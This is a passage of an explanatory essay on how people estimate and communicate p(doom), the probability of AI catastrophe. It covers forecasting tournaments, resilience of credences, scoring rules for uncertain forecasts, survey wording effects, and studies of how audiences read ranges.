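Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay replied that an uncertain risk could also be high, and suggested that policies should hold up in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that.

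### Forecasting without a base rate

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor have their own expectations about AI, and that numbers would express them more clearly than words like "negligible". If restrictions would increase the risk, it is fair to ask by how much.

The employee illustrates what numbers add with an example of two people, one who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. Both say they would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they largely expected it.

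The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, implies at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, which is ten times the sceptic's original 1 in a million. The employee seems not to have noticed, but the error supports the argument for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said that catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" and would become "very unlikely" after an attack.

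The employee also answers the complaint that another tournament might produce different figures. Forecasts should change as evidence arrives, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows how useful the changes can be. Metaculus opened a question about an invasion on December 11, 2021. Its forecasters gave a combined probability of 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24.

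That is one success, chosen after the event, and there are many past invasions to learn from. For AI, the employee suggests checking who has been right about shorter-term developments. Someone who keeps being surprised by AI progress may deserve less trust when they call the danger hype.

So far, this check hasn't separated the two sides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity. The institute's follow-up found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy on near-term questions and their long-term estimates of risk. Part of the problem, according to Morris (2023) in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, is that superforecasters and experts had agreed on many of the short-term questions, so the answers couldn't show which group was right about extinction.

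### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) is among the highest on the usual lists, advised in 2008 against turning hunches into what look like numerical probabilities, because "Numbers should come from numbers." More recently, he has said that asking for someone's p(doom) is unhelpful. He thinks people learn more about each other's views by asking what governments would have to do, at a minimum, to prevent extinction.

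The Good Judgment Project is evidence against the older advice, at least for world politics. Most of its forecasts came from judgment, and the agency that chose the questions did not try to choose ones that suited a mathematical model. Rounding the forecasts still made them less accurate. Alexander makes the same point about Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. He argues that an oil trader who uses their figures, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, will do better over the years than one who adds five percentage points to each. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that anyone who refuses to call such a number a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

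These replies depend on comparing forecasts with outcomes, which can't be done for AI catastrophe. Samotsvety's 17% deserves trust because about 17% of the events the team assigns that probability happen. Yudkowsky's advice may therefore be right about superintelligence even if it is wrong about impeachments. But the cyberattack example shows one benefit that doesn't require this feedback, since even a number based on a hunch can be checked for consistency with the same person's other numbers.

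Yudkowsky's alternative question has problems too. It doesn't specify whose policy it means, and several measures might work together when none would be enough alone. "Prevent extinction" also sounds all-or-nothing. Someone who thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 60% to 5% has to decide whether 5% counts as prevention, so they still need a probability. The question still has one advantage, which is that its answer describes a treaty, a ban or a safety standard that other people can examine and argue about.

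### What the number leaves out

Another objection is that a single number hides what people could do about the danger. Suppose Hanne thinks doom has a 90% chance if countries race to build superintelligence and a 5% chance if they proceed carefully. She is 95% sure that they will be careful, so her credence is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 9.25%.

Olu also says 9.25%, but he thinks the risk is the same whether countries race or not. For Hanne, caution is the only reason the number is so low. A politician who hears the number may conclude that caution is unnecessary.

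A forecast can also affect the outcome. If someone tells their spouse that the couple has an 8% chance of divorcing within five years, the spouse may take this as a sign of weak commitment and raise their own estimate to 14%. Similarly, a national leader who predicts that rival countries will never slow down their AI programmes also signals that his own country won't slow down.

Defenders of p(doom) reply that people can sensibly assign probabilities to things they control. Someone typing alone can assign a near-zero probability to saying "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, because they don't plan to say it. Most people also have little influence over AI. One defender estimates that the best and worst things he could do would change the probability of doom by less than 0.01 percentage points. That may be true of him, but it isn't true of a president or of the thousands of people who build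 these systems.

A better remedy is to give one number for each policy. Morris recommends asking how likely an outcome is if society takes one path or another, so that policymakers can use the answers to compare costs and benefits. Hanne's 90% and 5% would be two such numbers. Another reader of the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor objects that AI, unlike asteroids or climate change, has no natural no-precautions baseline. Companies must make their systems controllable to sell them, so some safety work will happen anyway. But forecasters can compare two specific policies, such as a signed treaty and no treaty, without imagining a world that takes no precautions.

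A single number also doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Suppose a man's gloomy temperament leads him to put the odds of extinction at 99 to 1. After studying a promising alignment technique, he lowers them to 9 to 1, or 90%. He still sounds more pessimistic than most people, although he has found evidence that favours survival by 11 to 1. Others would learn more from that evidence than from his final estimate.

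Averaging people's probabilities can also mislead if some of them have already adjusted towards others' numbers. For example, if one person guesses that a jar holds 1,000 beans, a better judge who would have guessed 5,000 might see that answer and write 3,000 as a compromise. The average is then 2,000 instead of the 3,000 that independent guesses would have given, because the first guess is counted twice. Averaging p(doom) figures from a survey can double-count opinions in the same way if some respondents give the conclusion of their own arguments and others have already moved towards expert opinion.

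### How far the answers spread

A number may also tell listeners little because the person who gives it could easily have given another. The evidence is mixed. People seem to keep to their figures when they hear opposing arguments, but to give different figures depending on how they are asked.

In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and several people answered zero. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The experts' estimates for 2030 varied even more, spanning about ten orders of magnitude.

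Counting in powers of ten exaggerates some of this disagreement. Two superforecasters who give 1 in a billion and 1 in a million differ by a factor of 1,000, but both would say that AI is not going to cause extinction. The experts' estimates span a narrower range, but their disagreement is more serious because a government would act very differently at 1 in 1,000 than at 50%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed the estimates of either the specialists or the superforecasters, although the organisers rewarded people for giving their best arguments. This stability is no sign of accuracy, since at least one of the two groups must be badly wrong.

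### Percentages and "1 in X"

Members of the public gave far less stable answers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When it asked for percentages, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give each risk as "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

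The follow-up asked people for odds instead of percentages, and it first gave them examples of very rare events. Either change could have lowered their answers. To separate the effects, researchers would need to show the same examples to people who answer in percentages, and also ask for odds after more common examples, such as rolling a five with a die.

The "1 in X" format has its own bias, so the low figure isn't necessarily the more accurate one. The format suits rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes, and someone who thinks catastrophe is 80% likely would have to write "1 in 1.25". Morris describes a more general problem, that people usually ignore small probabilities but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. If so, asking changes the answer, and people had neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million in mind beforehand.

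An employee of the institute expects the format to matter less for the experts, most of whom already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only the public. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because a 2% risk is ten times as large as a 0.2% risk. Among AI researchers, changing the wording of the question has moved the median from 5% to 10%.

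### From 2.76% to 17.42%

One forum writer's estimate shows how much a figure can depend on the method behind it. In 2025, the writer broke the argument for doom into a chain of claims, gave each a probability and arrived at 30.63%. This seemed too high given other people's views, so the writer reduced it to 2.76% by multiplying it by three factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried too.

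About a year later, the same writer published a new estimate of 17.42%. The new article gives the earlier result as 3.38%, starting from 37.5% before the discounts, so the writer had apparently revised the first calculation. The probability from the chain of claims had risen to 42.22%, which the old discounts would have reduced to 3.80%. What the writer had learned about AI in a year of rapid progress therefore raised the final figure by 0.4 points, and a change of method added the other 13.6.

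The writer had decided that two of the discounts were mistakes and replaced the third with a weighted average. The average gives 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, and 40% to the writer's own 42.22%. The writer calls the 60% largely arbitrary. A weight of 50% would have produced 21.6%, and 70% would have produced 13.3%.

The writer also applied the original discounts incorrectly and doesn't mention the error. The writer called them Bayes factors, which multiply odds, but multiplied the probability by them instead. With all three discounts, that method caps the answer at 9%, even for someone who starts out certain of doom. Applying them to the odds would have reduced the original 30.63% to 3.8% instead of 2.76%.

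The two decimal places in 17.42% don't indicate how certain the figure is, and the writer says it has wide error bars in both directions. But the writer also published every step, so readers can find the errors and substitute their own weights, which they couldn't do if they were given only "17%" or even "17%, with wide error bars".

### An interval around "the probability"

Language models' answers vary much less than people's. In Kauk's survey of 241 models, the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the figure for AI researchers. Newer models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among those released on or after March 5, 2026, compared with 5.5 among those released earlier.

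The models have learned from much the same published estimates, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions. Answers also vary when the same model gets the same question again. Only about half of the variation between single answers reflected consistent differences between models and settings, so Kauk averaged five answers for each. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

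The models' 90% intervals are harder to interpret than their estimates, because the prompt's request for bounds on "the probability" was ambiguous. The bounds might cover an objective chance, the estimate the model would give after more thought, or the range of answers from human experts. A model could give a different interval for each of these without changing its estimate.

The choice affects how to read the finding that maximum reasoning raised the upper bound by 2.7 percentage points but barely moved the estimate. Switching reasoning off lowered the upper bound by 1.5 points. The interval's growth with more reasoning makes more sense if it covers the different ways AI development might go, since longer reasoning could turn up more of the dangerous ones. If the interval were a prediction of how far more thought would change the answer, one would expect it to shrink as the model thought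 longer, because less thinking would remain.

It is also unsurprising that the upper bound rose but the estimate didn't. If only the highest 5% of a distribution moves up by 2.7 points, its mean rises by about 0.14 points, too little for this study to detect. If a model gives a median as its "best estimate", the upper tail can get much longer without changing that estimate.

Kauk published the prompt and the raw answers, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with different definitions of the interval. They might ask one group of models for the range of estimates that AI researchers would give, and another for the range in which each model's own estimate would fall after it read ten new papers on alignment. If both groups gave the same bounds, that would suggest models attach "90% confident" to their answers without working out what the interval is supposed to contain.

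## How to state a very uncertain credence

"80%, and wide" doesn't specify what the width measures. A speaker can choose from several clearer formats, which differ in how much information they give a listener and how soon anyone can check them. The examples in this table all concern doom by 2100.

| Format | Example | What a listener learns | What people can check early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "80%" | The speaker's credence | Whether it fits the speaker's other numbers |
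| Number with resilience | "80%, but a month of study would move me by about 12 points on average" | How settled the credence is | How far the speaker moves |
| Range without weights | "60% to 95%" | Which credences the speaker rules out | Very little |
| Scenario table | Weights on three possible worlds, and a probability of doom in each | Which facts matter, and how much | Which world is real, if research can settle it |
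| Conditional probabilities | "85% without a treaty, 50% with one" | How the risk depends on a policy or a fact | Whether the condition comes true |
| Full distribution | A curve over p | The speaker's whole view of p | Depends on what p is |

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology inside an AI lab, while outside it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The outsiders understand the number better, because by the averaging rule, someone with a credence of 10% thinks the risk is one in ten, however unsure they feel. But outsiders can't tell from the number that a few years of research might easily change it to 3% or 30%.

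Conditional statements let listeners disagree with one part of an argument and accept the rest. In a warning quoted by Axios, Christiano says he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could die if that happens. A listener who wants an overall probability still has to estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.

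Conditional probabilities can also mislead people about policy. Suppose someone thinks that governments will sign a treaty only after an AI disaster has shown how dangerous the technology is. Their credence in doom may then be higher given a treaty than without one, even if they are sure that any treaty would help. To advise a government, they should instead give the probability of doom if it adopted the treaty today. Whatever the government decides, nobody will ever see how the other choice would have turned out.

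Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities and have other tools for handling uncertainty.

### Resilience

A credence is resilient if it would hardly change whatever else the person learned. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who wrote about resilience in 1977, measured it by listing some other facts that wouldn't settle the question, finding the largest change that learning them could make to the probability, and subtracting that change from 1.

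Other measures use the typical change instead of the largest and can give very different figures. The safety test from earlier had a 0.2 probability of lowering a credence from 0.8 to 0.4 and a 0.8 probability of raising it to 0.9. The largest change is 40 points, so the credence has a resilience of 0.6 on Skyrms's measure. The average change is 16 points, the standard deviation is 20 points and the most probable change is 10 points. Two people could therefore say they expect to move by 10 points and by 20 points when describing the same test, because they are using different measures.

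The stated resilience of a credence also has to be consistent with the credence itself. If someone's credence in doom is 80%, the chance that more evidence will bring it down to 40% or less can be at most one in three, because otherwise their expected future credence would be below 80%. The limit is much tighter for very low credences. A sceptic who puts doom at one in a million can give at most a 1 in 100,000 chance to reaching 10%, so they can't consistently add that they have barely looked into it and might well say 10% after a week of reading.

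A credence can be resilient without being easy to explain. A forum writer uses "legibility" to mean how easily an audience can understand the reasons for an estimate. Someone who has used a coin-flipping app for years may be sure that it is fair, but a stranger who has never seen the app has only that person's word for it. Likewise, ten years of research may have made someone's 80% credence very resilient, but listeners would still need to see the reasons for it.

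### Lewis's formats

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis recommends keeping the exact number and saying how much it might change. Someone who puts the chance of a famine in South Sudan at 12% shouldn't round it to 10% to sound modest. They could say that five more hours of work would probably move their estimate by six points. Or they could give a 95% interval for what the median superforecaster would say, such as 0% to 45%.

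Lewis thinks an ordinary interval works best for a quantity people can eventually measure, such as a person's height. Nobody ever learns the "right" probability of a past election result, so for probabilities he suggests comparing one's estimate with a better estimate.

Another of his examples is a credence of 0.37, which an hour's thought might move "up or down by a factor of 2". Doubling gives 0.74 and halving gives 0.185, so halving must be twice as likely as doubling to keep the average at 0.37. A credence of 80% can't double, but the factor of 2 can apply to the odds instead. Odds of 4 to 1 could become 8 to 1 (89%) or 2 to 1 (67%), with probabilities of 60% and 40% respectively.

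The superforecaster format can fail to express a speaker's uncertainty about doom. Superforecasters have given very low probabilities of extinction from AI, so someone whose own credence is 80% might expect the superforecasters' median to fall between 0.1% and 5%. That interval excludes the speaker's own credence and describes a disagreement with the superforecasters. It would express doubt about the 80% only if the speaker thought they were better judges of this question.

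One reader of Lewis's essay questioned whether an organisation writing about climate change for the public should add such a clunky qualification. Lewis replied that major published estimates need it less because they should already be fairly resilient, but that the extra words are worthwhile when a number is important and uncertain. He agrees that it would be silly to tell a friend "I'll be back in 13 minutes, but more thought would change that by three minutes on average".

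Another reader worried that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker is an expert. Lewis answered that people fix on whatever number they hear, so the speaker might as well give the most accurate one, perhaps with "roughly" in front.

A third reader prefers ranges because they are short and easy for the public to understand. But participants in the discussion meant different things by a range, and a stranger who hears "30–50%" can't tell which one the speaker has in mind. One participant usually means an 80% interval for the credence they would reach after more thought. Another means they would buy a bet at the lower price and sell it at the higher one, with a bigger gap on confusing questions. A third thinks no single number can be justified.

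"Resilience" is ambiguous too. One commenter pointed out that it could refer to what a person will learn, what they could work out by thinking hard, or what a superforecaster would say in their place. Anyone describing a credence's resilience therefore needs to specify which of these they mean, and preferably give a date.

### What one outcome can test

Suppose a judge could survive doom and afterwards score people's distributions over p, the probability of doom. A is certain that p is 0.8, B is split evenly between 0.6 and 1, and C puts 80% on 1 and 20% on 0. If the judge applies squared error to the mean of each distribution, all three have an expected score of 0.16. Swapping distributions would not change their scores, so this rule gives them no reason to report their spread honestly.

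The judge might instead score every value of p in the distribution and average the results. With Y equal to 1 if doom occurs and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

E[(p − Y)²] = (mean − Y)² + spread².

B's honest report now has an expected score of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. B could lower this to 0.16 by pretending to be certain of 0.8. C would gain even more from pretending, because C's honest report has an expected score of 0.32. The judge could offer a bonus for wide distributions, but then all three would do best by reporting whatever spread gained them the most from the bonus.

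No cleverer rule can solve this. Whatever distribution R a person reports, and whatever rule the judge uses, the person's expected score is

0.8 × (score of R if doom occurs) + 0.2 × (score of R if it doesn't).

This is the same for A, B and C, so a report that is best for one is best for all three. One yes-or-no outcome can test the mean of a distribution but not its spread.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, study this problem in machine learning, where researchers have tried to train classifiers to report second-order distributions (distributions over probabilities) by scoring them against outcomes. They conclude that no such rule seems to reward honest reports the way squared error rewards honest probabilities. Some rules push the classifier towards distributions that are too narrow, and others towards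 distributions that are too flat. Bengs et al. think this is probably because the rules compare a second-order distribution with an outcome, when it should be compared with observed probabilities, which nobody has.

One of their theorems makes a stronger claim. It covers nearly continuous rules that give a better score whenever the mean probability of the actual outcome is higher. According to the theorem, an honest report under such a rule can't even tie for the best expected score. This can't be right as stated, because squared error applied to the mean is such a rule, and B's honest report ties for the best score under it. The weaker conclusion that no rule makes honesty the only best choice still holds.

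### Testing the spread with more outcomes

Two outcomes that share the same p can test the spread. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer before it predicts the other. As with the fair and biased coins compared earlier, seeing the first answer should change the prediction only if the model is unsure of p. The size of the change gives the spread:

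spread² = P(first) × [P(second, given the first) − P(first)].

For B, the probability of a second catastrophe after a first would be 0.68/0.8 = 85%, so the squared spread is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.8) = 0.04, as it should be. Johnson and colleagues prove that well-calibrated predictions of pairs also give a well-calibrated mean and spread. Their method did well on ambiguous pictures, where labels from several people supplied the pairs, but no such pairs exist for AI catastrophe.

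One can also check a forecaster's record over many questions. Suppose someone often says 80%, half the time with a narrow distribution and half the time with a wide one. If 95% of the narrow forecasts and 65% of the wide ones come true, the combined record matches the stated 80%, but the mean was too low for the narrow forecasts and too high for the wide ones. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which forecasts must be right on average within each group that shares the same distribution. If a forecaster meets this standard, listeners who know the mean learn nothing more from the spread about whether an event will happen.

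Ranges without weights are harder to score because the report with the best expected score depends on which probability in the range is used to calculate it. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, show that a scoring rule can reward an honest range if the person using the forecast helps to resolve this conflict. In a simplified version, a government announces that, after receiving the range, it will toss a coin to choose the lower or upper end, then act on that end and score it. A forecaster who accepts this method has a reason to report both ends honestly. If the government announced in advance that it would use the lower end, the forecaster could put anything at the upper end without affecting the score. Scoring either end still requires a known outcome.

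### Scoring a change of mind

People can forecast their own later credence and check the forecast without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% could give a 25% chance that their estimate will be below 70% a month from now, after a specified amount of reading. The outcome will be yes or no, so the forecast can be scored by squared error as usual. One such forecast shows very little, but a few dozen on different subjects would show whether the person tends to overestimate how settled their opinions are.

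People may need practice at giving intervals. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that software developers who estimated how long their work would take gave equally wide intervals whether researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. The width of a person's "90% interval" for their future credence could be just as unrelated to the stated confidence level.

A bigger problem is that people control their own stated credences. Someone who predicts that their credence will barely change can make the prediction come true by refusing to update. Lewis's interval for another forecaster's estimate avoids this problem, as long as the other forecaster doesn't know about the prediction.

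We can also check whether someone changes their mind too much. If they follow Bayes' rule, the expected sum of squared changes in their credence m equals the expected fall in m(1 − m), the measure of uncertainty used earlier. In the safety test, both are 0.04. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses this equality to test whether people update correctly.

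Suppose someone's p(doom) goes from 80% to 60% and back twice as the news changes. The squares of the four changes add up to 0.16. That is the total one would expect from a person who started at 80% and learned for certain whether doom will happen, but this person is as uncertain as before. This could be bad luck in one person's case, but if it were typical of people who state a p(doom), they would be overreacting to the news.

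*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes a related test for language models, based on the direction of the changes. Researchers plot each change in a belief against the belief just before it. If high credences tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the model has been overreacting, and if high ones rise further and low ones fall further, it has been entrenching its opinions. Both this test and the one based on squared changes can wrongly classify a rational agent as overreacting, so a result that suggests overreaction doesn't prove it.

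### How audiences read a range

Speakers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and others read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

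| What people read | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the report's writers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on trust in the source. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC site, a range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but didn't reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

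Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar result in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal warning clearly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

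It is probably safer to say "80%, with a range of 40% to 95%" than "80%, but I'm very unsure". But listeners may not notice how wide the range is. When Van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the range around an unemployment figure, people found the figure no less certain. In a study by Kerr and colleagues, 2,309 people in Britain read about daily deaths. Those who read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 found it no more uncertain than those who saw only the 591.

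Other experiments are less reassuring. In randomised trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (March 2025), Norwegians found health information less trustworthy when it showed a margin of error alongside a plain-language description. The effect was smaller among Americans and could have been due to chance. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review, suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, so a range like 40% to 95% may be poorly received.

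A range might also change how large the risk seems. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, cites three studies in which people judged a risk equally large whether they read one probability or a range. But *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* cites studies in which a range made the risk seem larger, and in which people treated its upper limit as the most reliable estimate. Some listeners might therefore interpret "80%, with a range of 40% to 95%" as 95%.

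None of these experiments used anything like p(doom). Statisticians count unemployment and hospital admissions, and the daily death forecast came from models that people could check within a week. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments notes that the experiments didn't cover numbers people attach to their own beliefs. People may even prefer a vague answer when they think a subject is unpredictable. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes studies of weather and climate forecasts in which people trusted intervals more than exact predictions. To find out how the public interprets a p(doom), researchers would have to show people the same 80% with and without a range and ask what they think the speaker believes.

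### Three ways to rewrite "normal, centred near 80%, wide"

If the speaker is unsure what the world is like, a scenario table is the best replacement. For doom by 2100, it might be:

| World | Weight | Doom in that world | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known alignment methods fail for superintelligence, and nobody finds better ones in time | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Alignment works, but only if developers slow down to do it properly | 30% | 70% | 21% |
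| Ordinary safety testing is enough | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 80% |

The distribution is wide, with a spread of 0.23, but it looks nothing like a bell curve. The speaker has to believe that the three worlds cover every possibility and don't overlap. They also commit to changing their credence by particular amounts. If research ruled out the first world and had no other bearing on the risk, their credence would have to fall to 23/40, or 57.5%. If it ruled out the third instead, their credence would have to rise to 87%. A critic can dispute any weight or probability separately.

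Someone who means that they could easily be talked out of 80% should make a resilience statement instead:

"My credence in doom by 2100 is 80%. If I spent a month on the best arguments from both sides, there's a 75% chance that I'd end up near 88% and a 25% chance that I'd end up near 56%."

The average of the two later credences is 80%, as it must be, and the average change is 12 points. The speaker can give this forecast without saying what would persuade them. If they spend the month reading and end up at 20%, they have to accept that they forecast the change badly, even if 20% is a better estimate than 80% was.

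The third speaker thinks the evidence is too thin for any exact number, and should give a range without weights:

"My credence in doom by 2100 is between 60% and 95%, and I don't consider any part of that range more probable than another, or as probable as another."

This speaker can't call the range "normal" or "centred near 80%", because a set of probabilities without weights has no shape and no mean. They are committed to thinking doom is more likely than heads on a fair coin, but not to any exact price for a bet on it. To decide on a policy that is worth adopting only if the risk is above 75%, they also need a decision rule for sets of probabilities. They can't avoid this by saying that the true probability is probably around 80%, because that would put weights back on the range.

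The same person could sincerely give both the table and the resilience statement. The spread of the credences after a month of reading is 0.14, smaller than the table's 0.23, which makes sense if a month isn't long enough to find out which world is real. But that person couldn't also give the range, because the table and the resilience statement both imply a credence of exactly 80%.
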